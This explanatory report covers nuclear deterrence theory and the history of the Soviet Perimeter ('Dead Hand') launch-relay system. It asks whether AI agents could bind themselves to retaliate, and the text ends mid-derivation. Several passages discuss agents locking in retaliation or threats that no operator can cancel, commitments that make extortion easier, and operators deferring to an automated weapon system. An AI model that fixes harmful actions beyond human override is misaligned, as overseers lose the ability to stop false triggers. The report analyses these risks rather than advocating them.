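# The Soviet Perimeter system and AI agents that bind themselves to retaliate

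## Deterrence and the threat that no one would want to carry out

Perimeter, which Western writers often call the "Dead Hand", is the Soviet and now Russian system for delivering a nuclear launch order after an attack has killed the leaders who would normally give it. It is one answer to the old problem in nuclear strategy of making an enemy believe that retaliation will come, even when the people who would order it may be dead or may have no good reason to do so. AI agents, programs that choose and carry out actions with little human direction, could in principle answer the same problem by building retaliation into the rules they act on.

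Deterrence means keeping someone from doing something by making him expect to be worse off if he does it. Between nuclear powers, he expects retaliation, a return strike by whatever weapons survive the first one. The return strike saves no one, so the threat of it is useful only before the first strike. For that reason, the American economist Thomas Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, described the theory of deterrence as a theory of "the skillful nonuse of military forces".

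Schelling also gave the word "threat" a usefully narrow meaning. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is only giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says that he will shoot, he is making a threat, because he would rather not shoot when the time came. That reluctance gives the trespasser an obvious reason to doubt him.

### A game with two moves

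A simple numerical example shows the same doubt. An attacker moves first and either attacks or leaves things as they are. If it attacks, the defender decides whether to retaliate. The illustrative figures below show how good or bad each outcome is for each side, with zero for the status quo.

| Outcome | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack without retaliation | 10 | −80 |
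| Attack with retaliation | −100 | −90 |

Retaliating costs the defender a further 10, perhaps because it draws another round of strikes.

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction. They start from the last decision, work out what the player making it would do, and use that answer to work out the decision before it. Here the defender decides last. The attack has already happened, so the defender gets −80 by holding back and −90 by retaliating, and it holds back. The attacker can predict this, so it expects 10 from attacking and 0 from not attacking, and it attacks. The game ends at (10, −80), although both sides knew the defender had the means to make the attack ruinous.

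If the defender binds itself, before the attacker moves, to retaliate against any attack, and the attacker knows this, then attacking brings the attacker −100 and restraint brings it 0. The attacker therefore holds back, and the game ends at (0, 0). Giving up the option not to retaliate leaves the defender 80 better off, and it never has to retaliate.

To make a commitment is to give up in advance the freedom to choose otherwise later, so that others will expect the bound action. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described the paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this, but the buyer wants to pay no more than $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that costs him $5,000 if he pays more than that. Paying even $16,500 would now cost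 him $21,500, more than the house is worth to him. Once the seller has seen the bet, he can take $16,000 or keep the house.

The buyer could still pay more, but he has made it too expensive. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, defines a commitment as something that is either impossible or significantly costly to go back on. In the game above, any penalty larger than 10 for failing to retaliate would therefore work as well as a machine that removed the choice. According to Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who built much of the modern theory of games like this one, credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether a player can make firm commitments.

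### How likely does retaliation have to be?

An attacker will seldom be certain either way. The credibility of a threat is how probable the other side thinks it is that the threat will be carried out. Call that probability *p*. The attacker gains 10 with probability 1 − *p* and loses 100 with probability *p*, so an attack is worth on average

10(1 − *p*) − 100*p* = 10 − 110*p*.

This falls below zero, the value of not attacking, once *p* is greater than 1/11, or about 9 per cent. In Schelling's general form, if the gain from an unpunished attack is 1 and the loss from a punished one is *X* (here 10), the threat works when the probability of retaliation is above 1/(1 + *X*).

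The required chance of retaliation is only one in eleven, which makes the puzzle somewhat less difficult, because the defender need not convince anyone that it would certainly retaliate. Anger might make retaliation that likely, as might a standing order that nobody was left to cancel. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling treated a country's defence of its own territory as credible even when nobody announces it. He thought countries had to work to make threats on behalf of others credible, and he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American missiles would be fired for France.

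The threshold rises with the value of a successful attack. If success were worth 100 to the attacker instead of 10, the probability of retaliation would have to exceed one half. The threshold also rises if the attacker fears the consequences of waiting. Suppose success is still worth 10, but the attacker suspects that the defender is about to strike first and so values waiting at −50 instead of 0. Attacking is then better unless *p* is above 6/11, about 55 per cent. This is why Schelling insisted that a deterrent threat has to come with an assurance that the other side will not be struck if it holds back. The threat of retaliation does not restrain an attacker that expects to be hit either way, and that expectation gives it a reason to attack sooner.

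The defender may also be unable to retaliate. A decapitation strike is an attack meant to destroy a state's leaders and their communications before they can order retaliation. It lowers *p* without weakening anyone's resolve. If the leaders would certainly retaliate given the chance, but the attacker thinks it has a 95 per cent chance of silencing them first, *p* is 5 per cent, and on the original figures the attack is worth 4.5. Perimeter mainly addresses the danger that nobody would be left to retaliate, but a machine that launches by itself would in principle also remove the danger that the defender would not want to.

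### Deterrent and compellent threats

All the threats so far have been deterrent, meaning that one side threatens to act only if the other does something forbidden. A compellent threat is a threat to act unless the other side does or concedes something. According to NIDS (2019), a research institute of Japan's defence ministry, the demand may be to start doing something new, stop doing something, or undo something already done.

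Deterrence and compellence are easier to tell apart in practice than in a slogan. Schelling, who proposed the word "compellence", distinguished them by who has to move first. A state that mines its border can wait indefinitely, and whoever crosses makes the decision to set off the mines. A state that wants its neighbour to withdraw must set a deadline, because otherwise the neighbour can always comply tomorrow. It must also say how far back is far enough. Often it must begin the punishment to be believed, so the punishment has to be something it can bear while it waits for an answer. It must also convince the neighbour that one concession will not lead to another demand, whereas the state behind the minefield proves its good faith simply by leaving its neighbour alone.

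Extreme punishments therefore suit deterrence better than they suit forcing someone to act. A threat far out of proportion to what it protects can still deter, because if it works, it is never carried out. Someone who threatens to throw a large bomb unless the people in front of him move is in a weaker position, because they need not believe him until he throws it, and by then there is nothing left to bargain over.

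But better means of commitment would help extortion as well as deterrence. An agent that can bind itself to retaliate if attacked can presumably also bind itself to do harm unless paid. Hammond and colleagues warn that the ability to make credible commitments may also allow credible threats, and so make extortion easier. Extortionists can even benefit from commitments that look benign. Ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until he pays, works better if the criminal can guarantee that payment will get the data back.

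### Fixing retaliation in a policy

An AI agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does based on what it observes. The policy may be a few lines of code in a simple program, but in an agent built on a large language model, it lies in the model's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and the instructions the model is given.

Fixing retaliation in an agent's policy would take two steps: making retaliation its response whenever its observations count as an attack, and preventing any later change to that response, whether by an operator's order, a software update or the agent's own recalculation. Without the second step, the agent is not committed. An agent that recalculates its best move at every turn is like the free defender in the game. After an attack, it compares payoffs of −80 and −90 and holds back, whatever it announced beforehand.

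Hammond and colleagues think there will be incentives to build systems that can commit in this way, and many of the uses they have in mind are cooperative. For example, an AI system could be bound to erase confidential information after seeing it, whereas a person cannot promise to forget it. They also recognize that the same incentive applies to threats, since some may be credible only to the extent that no human can step in, which is a reason to hand them over to a machine.

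### Binding, verifiable, accurate

Whether a fixed threat of this kind would keep the peace depends on three properties, which can come apart.

A threat is binding if the party that made it can no longer back out when the time comes. Commitments vary in how binding they are, and they are often easier to escape than they appear. Schelling noticed that the house buyer could be released from his bet. The seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release him, pointing out that otherwise there will be no sale above $16,000 and nothing for the third party to collect. An AI agent has the same weakness if its owner keeps a password that cancels retaliation, because an attacker may pressure the owner to use it.

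A threat is verifiable if the other side can check, before it acts, that the threat is real and binding. In the game, a defender that binds itself in secret gains nothing, because the attacker still expects no retaliation and attacks. Both then end up at (−100, −90), the worst outcome in the game. Schelling called an unseen commitment a "needless surrender of flexibility". But to prove that a weapon or a command post exists, a state may have to reveal information that helps an enemy defeat it. Software looks more promising, because one program can in theory read another's code, a possibility that theorists have worked out in some detail. Hammond and colleagues note that this approach had yet to find practical applications, and that people who deploy an agent may claim to be running one system while running another.

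A threat is accurate if it is carried out only when it should be. Retaliation when no attack has taken place is a false trigger, and any policy of retaliation risks one because the agent responds to what it observes, which may be wrong. The game makes commitment look attractive because it leaves out false triggers. If the defender loses 90 in a false trigger, the same as in a real exchange, and the device prevents every deliberate attack, installing it still leaves the defender worse off when the chance of a false trigger is more than eight-ninths of the chance of the attack it prevents. If the chance of an attack were 1 in 1,000 a year, a device that misfired more often than about once in 1,100 years would do its owner more harm than good. This calculation also leaves out the loss of 100 to the other side, which had not attacked.

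Schelling used a watchdog to illustrate this kind of accident. If a dog that is readier to bite burglars is also readier to bite people walking past, the best dog is one just fierce enough to keep burglars out. With the numbers used here, a device that answered an apparent attack one time in ten would still barely deter, and it would produce a tenth as many false triggers as one that always answered. But it would leave almost no margin for error in judging what the attacker wants.

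The usual remedy for false triggers is to let a person stop the machine, but this conflicts directly with the first property. Anyone who can call off retaliation against an attack that never happened can probably also call it off against a real one. A veto also does little good if nobody uses it. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both people on board. According to Hammond and colleagues, its operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it instead.

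If AI agents could fix retaliation in their policies, would this create stability because others believed the threat, or lead to disasters because no one could stop it from being carried out?

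## How Perimeter works

To retaliate after its leaders have died, a country needs someone who still has the authority to order the strike, and a way to get the order to missiles whose ordinary telephone and radio links may no longer work. Strictly speaking, Perimeter only delivers the order. Many writers use the name for the whole arrangement, including the rules about who may give the order, which accounts for some of the long argument over whether Perimeter is automatic.

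Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has published Perimeter's procedure. Outsiders have reconstructed it from interviews with retired officers and weapons designers, a few archival documents and, more recently, articles by Russian veterans. These sources agree fairly well on the order of events, but much less on how many of those events happen without human involvement.

### From warning to launch

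The sequence starts when early-warning satellites detect the launch of enemy missiles. Radars pick up the warheads later in their flight, and duty officers at the General Staff, the top military command, judge whether the attack is real. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of Pavel Podvig's reference book on Russia's nuclear arsenal, a "missile attack" signal then activates Kazbek, a communications network that connects the supreme commander (the head of state) with the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.

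Soviet leaders would have very little time to order retaliation. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a collection of interviews that American researchers conducted for the US Defense Department, includes figures from Varfolomei Korobushin, a retired general who had been responsible for the control systems of the Strategic Rocket Forces. Satellites could see an American launch about 30 minutes before impact, but officers did not treat the attack as confirmed until radar had established where the missiles were heading, about 14 minutes before the first one landed. If the leaders then took 10 minutes to decide, and the order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, fewer than four minutes would remain. Korobushin thought this was enough, but the leaders would have to be alive and within reach of a terminal.

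At this stage, the supreme commander can issue a preliminary command instead of ordering a launch. This command unlocks the transmission of a launch order and lets command posts act later if set conditions are met. Without it, the launch order probably cannot go out. If the warning turns out to be false, no missile will have left its silo.

The Soviet design also prevented the leader from starting a war alone. He could not send the launch order unless the early-warning system had produced a "missile attack" signal. To strike first, he and the defence minister would have had to order officers at the central command post to generate that signal by hand.

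A command post may launch without hearing from the leadership only if three conditions hold. The supreme commander must have given his authorisation beforehand, equipment at the post must show that the post has lost contact with him, and detectors must have recorded nuclear explosions on national territory. The detectors apparently measure seismic shocks and other effects of a blast.

Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command and control, described the logic in more detail to the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who published his account in *Wired* in 2009. In his version, a senior official switches the system on in a crisis, and it starts monitoring its sensors. If they indicate a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil, the system checks for a working link to the General Staff's war room. If the link works and no further signs of attack appear for some time, probably 15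 minutes to an hour, the system shuts down, because officials who could order a counterattack are presumably still alive. If the link is dead, authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker.

Each check makes a false trigger less likely. An earthquake might shake the seismic sensors, and a broken cable might cut off Moscow, but neither would be enough by itself. When the American interviewer, John Hines, asked about earthquakes, Korobushin answered that the system was normally off. But the checks are not fully independent, because one stray warhead on Moscow could both cause an explosion and cut off communications. The system's response would then depend on how many explosions the detectors must register, and no public source gives the number.

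According to *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman's history of the late Cold War arms race, three duty officers worked in the bunker, a globe-shaped structure deep underground. If the conditions held, the officers would have to decide whether to launch the command missiles.

A command missile carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead. Korobushin said that the silos for these missiles could withstand 240 kilograms of pressure per square centimetre, compared with a little over 100 for ordinary Soviet silos. The missile flies over the country's missile fields and broadcasts the launch order and the authorisation codes for 20 to 50 minutes, according to Podvig's chapter. Missiles in silos that survived the attack receive the signal and launch without any action by their crews. Submarines and bombers probably receive the order too, either directly or through relay stations.

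This last step is automatic in every account. Hines and colleagues also interviewed Andrian Danilevich, who had advised the chiefs of the General Staff on doctrine. He pointed out that the United States had built a similar system earlier, with radio transmitters on some of its Minuteman missiles. But Hines noted that a person had to launch the American transmitter missiles.

Even a backup that usually failed could make a difference. In the earlier numerical example, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of silencing the leaders faced a 5 per cent probability of retaliation, which was too low to deter it. If a backup gets the order through in a fraction *q* of the cases in which the leaders are silenced, the probability of retaliation rises to 0.05 + 0.95*q*, which passes the threshold of 1/11 once *q* exceeds about 0.043. On those figures, a backup that worked one time in twenty would be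 enough to deter the attacker. But the attacker would have to know about the backup, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

### Why wait for the first explosions?

Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, writes that from the early 1970s the Soviet Union planned mainly for retaliation after ride-out, which means absorbing the attack and then firing whatever weapons are left. A state with this plan needs a launch order that can still be carried out if its leaders are killed, whereas a state that plans to fire before any enemy warhead lands needs its leaders to survive for only a few minutes.

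The best evidence for this comes from Gennady Khromov, who worked from the 1960s with the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons programmes. He handwrote comments on a copy of Podvig's book, and Podvig translated and published them after Khromov died. The book had described launch on warning, meaning a launch before any enemy warhead has landed, as one of the main Soviet options, and Khromov corrected this in his comments.

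Khromov distinguished three Soviet terms. A *vstrechnyy* strike is launch on warning. An *otvetno-vstrechnyy* strike, or launch under attack, is launched during the attack, after some warheads have reached their targets. An *otvetnyy* strike is retaliation after riding out the attack. Under Khromov's definition, the order for an *otvetno-vstrechnyy* strike could go out only after the first nuclear explosions on the attacked country's territory, so the term does not mean launch on warning, as Western writers had often assumed.

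Khromov gave practical reasons for preferring to wait. Launch under attack requires very high readiness, fast communications and missiles that can fly through the effects of nearby explosions. Retaliating after riding out the attack requires launchers and command posts that can survive it, which he considered easier to achieve, and waiting gives the leaders longer to decide. Keeping both options also made an attacker less sure of what its strike would accomplish.

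The warning system gave planners another reason for this design. American commanders expected both satellites and radars to detect an attack, so that one could check the other. Soviet commanders could not count on having both in time, because their satellites did not cover every place from which an enemy might launch, and geography left little time between a radar warning and the first impacts. An explosion on Soviet soil was much harder to mistake for something else. The preliminary command suited these circumstances because it let leaders respond to a warning at once without doing anything irreversible.

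None of this was possible with the missiles of the 1960s. Danilevich recalled that crews needed five or six hours to fuel them and attach their warheads, so the plan was to strike early with as much as possible. Around 1970 the Soviet Union acquired missiles that crews could keep fuelled and fire within a minute or two. Launch under attack became a serious option only in the early 1980s, when designers hardened the R-36M2, a heavy missile known in the West as a version of the SS-18, to survive flight through nuclear blasts. According to Khromov, this programme cost as much as building hardened silos had a decade earlier.

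Other insiders disagreed with him. Korobushin said his main objective had been a system that could launch as soon as it detected enemy launches, and that he thought he had achieved it. Viktor Surikov, who had spent more than thirty years building and testing missiles, told Hines and colleagues that well-informed Soviet leaders did not believe their forces could survive an attack and respond effectively, and that the basic posture was to strike first.

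Khromov and Korobushin may disagree partly over terminology. Korobushin said his forces were preparing for an *otvetno-vstrechnyy* strike, which Khromov defines as one that comes after the first explosions. But a system that launches "as soon as launches were detected" does not fit that definition, and Surikov's claim directly contradicts Khromov's. The three men also had different areas of knowledge: Khromov dealt with weapons programmes and the decisions behind them, Korobushin with the machinery that sent orders, and Surikov with how well missiles worked. Khromov's account fits the design of the command system best, since nobody would need a preliminary command and explosion detectors to fire on warning alone, although the design is not evidence of what a frightened leader would have done with it.

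### Building and testing the system

At first, the General Staff sent launch orders to missile units over the general-purpose military communications network (Podvig, 2025, *False alarms and incidents*). Such a network would be a natural target for a decapitation strike, a possibility Soviet officials took seriously. The National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* reports that almost everyone Hines interviewed had believed the United States was preparing for a first strike.

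In 1974, a secret government decree assigned the Yuzhnoye design bureau in Dnepropetrovsk, in Soviet Ukraine, to develop a command missile. The Russian business outlet RBC, in *Что такое система «Мертвая рука» («Периметр») и как она работает*, gives the decree's number as 695-227 and lists enemy jamming among the dangers that prompted it. RBC takes these details from the government newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*. They are plausible, but the decree is not public.

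The designers put the transmitter on an existing intercontinental missile, though accounts differ about which one. Flight tests ran from 1979 to 1986. Six of the seven launches succeeded, and the other was a partial success. Mobile versions followed. Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia's nuclear launch order?*, lists Gorn, based on the Pioneer missile (the SS-20 in Western terms), and Sirena, based on the Topol. Another version, Sirena-M, was due by 2025.

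The best-known test took place on 13 November 1984. American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles that took off 40 minutes apart and saw nothing remarkable in them. Nine years later, Bruce Blair, a former US missile launch officer then at the Brookings Institution, explained their purpose in a *New York Times* article, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993). According to Blair, the General Staff began the exercise from a simulated war room in Leningrad by sending a message to a radio station in the Moscow military district. The station passed a launch order to a command missile at Kapustin Yar, a test range in southern Russia. In flight, that missile relayed the order to an SS-18 in Kazakhstan, which flew to a test area on the Kamchatka peninsula.

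According to *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*, as reported by RBC, the command missile took off from near Polotsk, in Belarus. Blair places the launch at Kapustin Yar, but the two accounts otherwise agree that an SS-18 in Kazakhstan received the order and flew to Kamchatka. Kapustin Yar is better supported, because Blair had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials had confirmed key details for him. Smith (2009), in *The Dead Hand*, also gives Kapustin Yar, but he wrote long after Blair and may not be an independent source. Blair identified the command missile as an SS-20, which is carried by truck, so the type of missile doesn't establish the launch site.

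Perimeter went on combat duty in January 1985. Russian and Western accounts both give this date, which makes it one of the firmer ones in the system's history. It is hard to reconcile with the accounts of witnesses who remember a finished system several years earlier.

### How automatic was it?

This report distinguishes two ways of operating Perimeter. In crew-operated mode, machines signal that the conditions for launch are met and a person gives the order. Russian sources call this the "automated" mode, which has confused many readers. In automatic mode, once someone has switched the system on, it launches when its conditions are met, with no further human decision.

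Blair's article made Perimeter famous as a nearly automatic system. He wrote that a small team had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else ran by itself. Equipment detected explosions and the loss of contact with the General Staff, assembled a launch order with its unlock codes, and sent it by buried antenna to command missiles up to 600 miles away.

Yarynich, one of Blair's sources, later corrected this picture. He agreed that the command missiles would launch other missiles without local crews, but insisted that people in a protected command post made the final decision. He wrote about Soviet command and control at length in a 2003 book, *C3: Nuclear Command, Control Cooperation*. By 2007 Blair was calling the system semi-automatic.

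The Hines interviews contain the most direct testimony from other insiders. Four of these insiders described the trigger in 1992 and 1993, and their accounts do not agree.

| Witness | Former position | Account of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin | Deputy chief of staff, Strategic Rocket Forces | An automatic system existed. Light, radioactivity and blast pressure would set it off, and nobody had to press a button. Leaders would switch it on only in a crisis. |
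| Danilevich | Adviser on doctrine to the chiefs of the General Staff | The Soviet Union built command missiles but rejected an automatic trigger, which could have started a nuclear war by accident. |
| Vitalii Kataev | Official in the Communist Party's defence department | The system was working by the early 1980s. Leaders would activate it by hand in a crisis, and sensors would then trigger it. |
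| Surikov | Deputy director of a missile research institute | His team designed the sensor trigger, but Marshal Akhromeev, chief of the General Staff, turned it down and it "was never realized". |

Surikov also said that Akhromeev had rejected the automatic trigger on Korobushin's advice. If so, Korobushin had helped to stop the automatic system some years before he told Hines, in December 1992, that it existed. He may have confused a design he knew well with the equipment the Soviet Union deployed. He was also answering a question about American plans to target the Soviet leadership, and he wanted to show that such plans would have been futile. As a former rocket officer speaking to an American, he had good reason to make retaliation sound certain.

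The interview records are uneven. An assistant wrote up Korobushin's interview from notes, and Hines did the same for Surikov's. Danilevich's interview was taped, but the transcriber could not make out a few words in the sentence about whether anyone was building the automatic trigger. Danilevich then said plainly that the idea "was rejected and it was not developed in practice". He explained that it was a dangerous business "because automation is automation".

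Danilevich's and Surikov's testimony deserves the most weight. Danilevich knew the General Staff's decisions, and Surikov had designed the device and had no obvious reason to claim falsely that it was rejected. Podvig's chapter fits their testimony. It describes an early plan in which the command missiles would have launched unless someone sent an order to stop within a fixed time. Planners dropped the idea because they might not have been able to stop the launch. An archival document from 1985 also describes automatic operation as a proposal that had yet to receive proper attention.

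Much of the later literature traces back to Yarynich, so it provides less independent confirmation than its size suggests. He was a source for Blair and Thompson, and the notes to Podvig's chapter list Blair's and Yarynich's writings among its main sources. Hoffman also describes a crew making the decision, and says that Soviet planners found the fully automatic version crazy once they saw it on paper. But *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, the summary of his book on his own website, refers to "an automatic retaliatory system", which shows how easily the rejected design can be confused with the real one.

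Russian newspapers merge them more thoroughly. RBC, citing the state news agency RIA Novosti, describes a Perimeter that queries the General Staff, then tries Kazbek, and decides on a nuclear strike by itself if neither answers. This account is not attributed to any named engineer or officer, and it deserves little confidence. The official confirmation came in 2011, when Sergei Karakayev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, told a newspaper that Perimeter was on combat duty and that its missiles could relay a launch order if ordinary links had failed. His statement confirms the radio relay but does not establish whether a person or a machine gives the order.

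Podvig has long argued that even the name is misleading. In his view, Perimeter is one of several communication systems, and the supposed Dead Hand is the Soviet approach to command as a whole. That approach combined a preliminary command, reserve command posts in the mountains and in the air, and permission for those posts to act if they lost contact with the leadership. Destroying every command missile would not have disabled this approach as long as another channel still worked.

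### The command post under Kosvinsky Kamen

The argument revived in September 2026, when the *Sunday Times*, the Danish outlet Danwatch and the Dossier Center, a Russian investigative group, published a joint investigation of a bunker under Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the northern Urals. The military calls the bunker Object 1335. The reporters reviewed about 2.5 million Russian documents and public records, as well as satellite images and soldiers' photographs, according to The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026).

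Construction became particularly extensive in 2018, and purchasing peaked in 2020 and 2021. The reporters calculated that the builders had bought about 20,000 tonnes of steel, and they found references to at least 24 underground chambers. The main and emergency exits are about 2.5 kilometres apart. In 2020 alone, contractors used more than 360 kilometres of cable. These figures are good evidence that Russia expanded a command post built to survive a nuclear war, but they do not show what rules the people inside follow.

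The investigation relied on retired officers to link the site to Perimeter. Major General Viktor Khalin, who had helped to develop Perimeter and later worked on the upgrade, wrote in 2022 that work was under way to put its control equipment at the site on experimental duty. A Colonel Andreyev wrote in 2025 that the facility had gone on combat duty in 2023. Khalin has since written that the system can work either with a crew or automatically.

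Khalin is a better source on this point than any journalist because he worked on the equipment. But he was writing for fellow veterans about his own achievement, in articles that foreign governments could read, and Russia gains if they believe him. He described what the system could do but did not claim that anyone had switched on its automatic mode, which would have no effect until the leadership did so.

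The investigators described their findings as a revival of the Dead Hand. Podvig replied that the system could not have been reactivated because it was never switched off. His evidence is a poster, found by the Dossier Center itself, about the history of the unit that runs the bunker. According to the poster, planners first proposed a command post with "absolute" protection between 1975 and 1980. The purpose given in 1981 was a backup central command post for the Strategic Rocket Forces. Surveyors confirmed that year that radio signals could pass unusually well through the mountain's rock, and construction began in 1982.

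Podvig also wrote that automatic operation is not new because the capability existed in the 1980s. This is harder to reconcile with the other evidence. Surikov said that nobody built the sensor trigger, and Podvig wrote in 2006 that Perimeter had never had an automatic response. These statements are consistent if Podvig means that the wider command system could have run without a crew once the preliminary command had been issued, though the Soviet Union never operated it that way. Only Korobushin and Kataev claimed to know of a working automatic trigger, so the 1980s capability remains less certain than the decision not to use it.

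He also argues that the two modes differ less than they seem to. An officer sealed inside a mountain turns a key when a light shows that the conditions for launch are met. Engineers could instead connect the signal directly to the launch mechanism. If the officer always follows the procedure, the result is the same.

Khodorkovsky takes the opposite view, because a person can hesitate, doubt the information and check it again. The value of this depends on what the officer can check. If he has lost contact with Moscow and has only his instruments, he may be unable to tell a real attack from a fault that affects all of them at once. He can still wait, though, which a wired connection would not do. In the earlier numerical example, this means the crew makes retaliation slightly less certain in exchange for one more chance to stop a false trigger.

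Podvig thinks the greater danger lies earlier in the sequence, when officers assess the warning and the leadership issues the preliminary command. Computers already do part of that work. If leaders routinely issued the command whenever the warning system reported an attack, the crew in the mountain would be the only people left who might decide against a launch.

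## The automatic system proposed in 1985, and why Perimeter was secret

In 1985, the year Perimeter went on combat duty, Oleg Belyakov argued for taking the crew out of the decision to retaliate. Belyakov headed the department of the Communist Party's Central Committee that dealt with the arms industry. In an internal document on making the strategic forces more effective, he complained that a proposal "extremely important from the military and political point of view" had not received enough attention. The proposal was for a fully automated retaliation system, which the top command would switch on in a crisis. Belyakov added in brackets that this would be done "with a notification to the adversary".

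Podvig published the passage in 2006 on his website, *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces*, and compared it with *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film. In the film, the Soviet Union has a device that will kill everyone on earth if anyone attacks the country, but it has not yet announced the device when a rogue American general sends his bombers to attack. Dr. Strangelove, an adviser to the American president, points out that such a machine is useless if nobody knows about it. The strategist Herman Kahn had already listed persuasiveness as one of the things a deterrent needs. Belyakov evidently understood that other countries had to know about the system, since his proposal included announcing it.

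Podvig thinks the leaders would have switched on automatic mode at the start of a crisis by issuing the preliminary command, and would have told the adversary that they had done so. The last human decision might then have come days before any attack, when nobody knew whether there would be one.

Leaving the system off in quiet times would have limited the risk of a false trigger, but the notification could have made a crisis worse. According to *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, putting nuclear forces on high alert is potentially destabilising because the other side may take it as a sign of willingness to strike. Washington would have learned from Belyakov's notification that killing the Soviet leaders would no longer prevent retaliation, but also that those leaders thought war was close. An attacker that fears being struck first is much harder to deter, so while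 the notification could have raised the chance of retaliation, it could also have raised the chance needed to deter an attack.

Leaders and their staffs can also make mistakes. Podvig recounts an incident from Yarynich's book in which the command centre of the Strategic Rocket Forces sent the preliminary command in error. Only one missile division followed procedure and raised its readiness, because the others recognised the mistake. Equipment in automatic mode would have accepted the command as valid, leaving only the sensors to prevent a launch.

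Belyakov's complaint is good evidence that the Soviet Union was not running Perimeter automatically in 1985. He would hardly have protested that a proposal was being neglected if the forces had already adopted it. The complaint also counts against Kataev's memory of a working sensor trigger, because Kataev apparently worked in the department that Belyakov headed. It fits better with Yarynich's recollection that Soviet engineers had designed several fully automatic systems before 1985 and that the high command had rejected them all.

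The evidence for later years is thinner. Khodorkovsky reports Podvig's view that no document shows the Soviet system ever working in fully automatic mode, but very few documents about it are public. Belyakov was responsible for weapons production, and one sentence from him does not show what the General Staff thought of the idea. It does show that he wanted to tell the Americans about a system that did not exist, which is odd because the Soviet Union was keeping its existing system, Perimeter, secret from them.

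### Why hide a deterrent?

The secrecy seems to have worked. George Shultz, the American secretary of state for most of Ronald Reagan's presidency, later said he had never heard of Perimeter. The system therefore did nothing to make the Soviet threat to retaliate more credible, even if it made the Soviet Union better able to carry it out.

In *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, Thompson (2009) considered three explanations for Perimeter's secrecy: the Soviet military kept almost everything secret, it feared the United States would find a way to disable the system, and it had built the system mainly to restrain its own leaders.

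The habit of secrecy is well documented. Yuli Kvitsinsky, the lead Soviet arms negotiator at the time, told Thompson, "I was never told about Perimeter." In February 2009, almost two decades after the Cold War, Thompson raised the subject with Vladimir Dvorkin, a former official of the Strategic Rocket Forces, and was soon shown to the door. Officers with this habit would have hidden Perimeter unless they had a special reason to reveal it.

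Thompson doubted that habit alone could explain what looked like an enormous strategic error. But secrecy may not have looked like an error to the officers responsible. Hines and colleagues asked Korobushin whether Soviet strategists had used the concept of deterrence. He answered that the leadership perhaps had but, speaking as a military man, said that planners based all their calculations about forces on carrying out a retaliatory strike. They had worked out that destroying 40 to 45 per cent of the American economy would count as unacceptable damage. Such a planner wants to know whether the launch order will reach the missiles, and may give little thought to what the enemy believes. Belyakov's document shows that at least one senior official did think about what the enemy believed. Habit therefore doesn't explain why the leadership stayed silent once someone had suggested an alternative,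 though it does explain why silence was the default.

The fear of sabotage is easier to understand. In an interview published by the American public broadcaster KPBS (2009), Thompson said that telling the United States about Perimeter would have given the Americans a better chance to "disable, or trick it, or destroy it". Some parts of the system were fixed in place. Blair, in a passage that a reader quoted on Podvig's website, described hardened radio nodes near Moscow that could launch the command missiles, and wrote that they had grown vulnerable over the years. An enemy who knew what these nodes did would presumably make them priority targets.

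Deceiving the system would require more detailed knowledge. An attacker who knew that a working link to the General Staff could make the system shut down might try to leave one line intact or imitate a working one.

These are strong reasons to hide locations and procedures, but weaker reasons to hide that a backup existed. The Soviet Union could have announced that destroying Moscow would not prevent retaliation and said nothing more. But Washington might not have believed an announcement without details, and its intelligence agencies would certainly have started looking for the system, perhaps beginning with the strange pair of missile launches in November 1984.

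Russia later gave up some secrecy. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno (2026), the base of an earlier generation of mobile command missiles, near Yurya in the Kirov region, is public knowledge because Russia and the United States exchanged data under arms control treaties. Mobile missiles can leave their base in a crisis, so revealing the base is less risky than revealing a silo or a buried antenna.

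### Restraining one's own leaders

Thompson gave most weight to self-deterrence, which means keeping one's own leaders from launching early by assuring them that retaliation will still be possible later. His sources were Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official. Zheleznyakov said the purpose was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists", because revenge would follow whatever happened. Yarynich said the system existed "to avoid a tragic mistake".

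To illustrate the argument with numbers, suppose a leader sees an alarm that is real with probability *a*. If he launches by mistake, he starts a needless nuclear war, which we count as a loss of *W* = 100. If the attack is real and his country never retaliates, the loss is *R* = 50. If he waits and the attack is real, the system retaliates with probability *g*. We leave out the damage from the attack itself because it is the same whether he launches or waits.

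Launching at once is a mistake only if the alarm is false, so its average cost is (1 − *a*)*W*. Waiting costs something only if the attack is real and the system then fails, so its average cost is *a*(1 − *g*)*R*. Launching at once therefore pays only if

*a* > *W* / (*W* + (1 − *g*)*R*).

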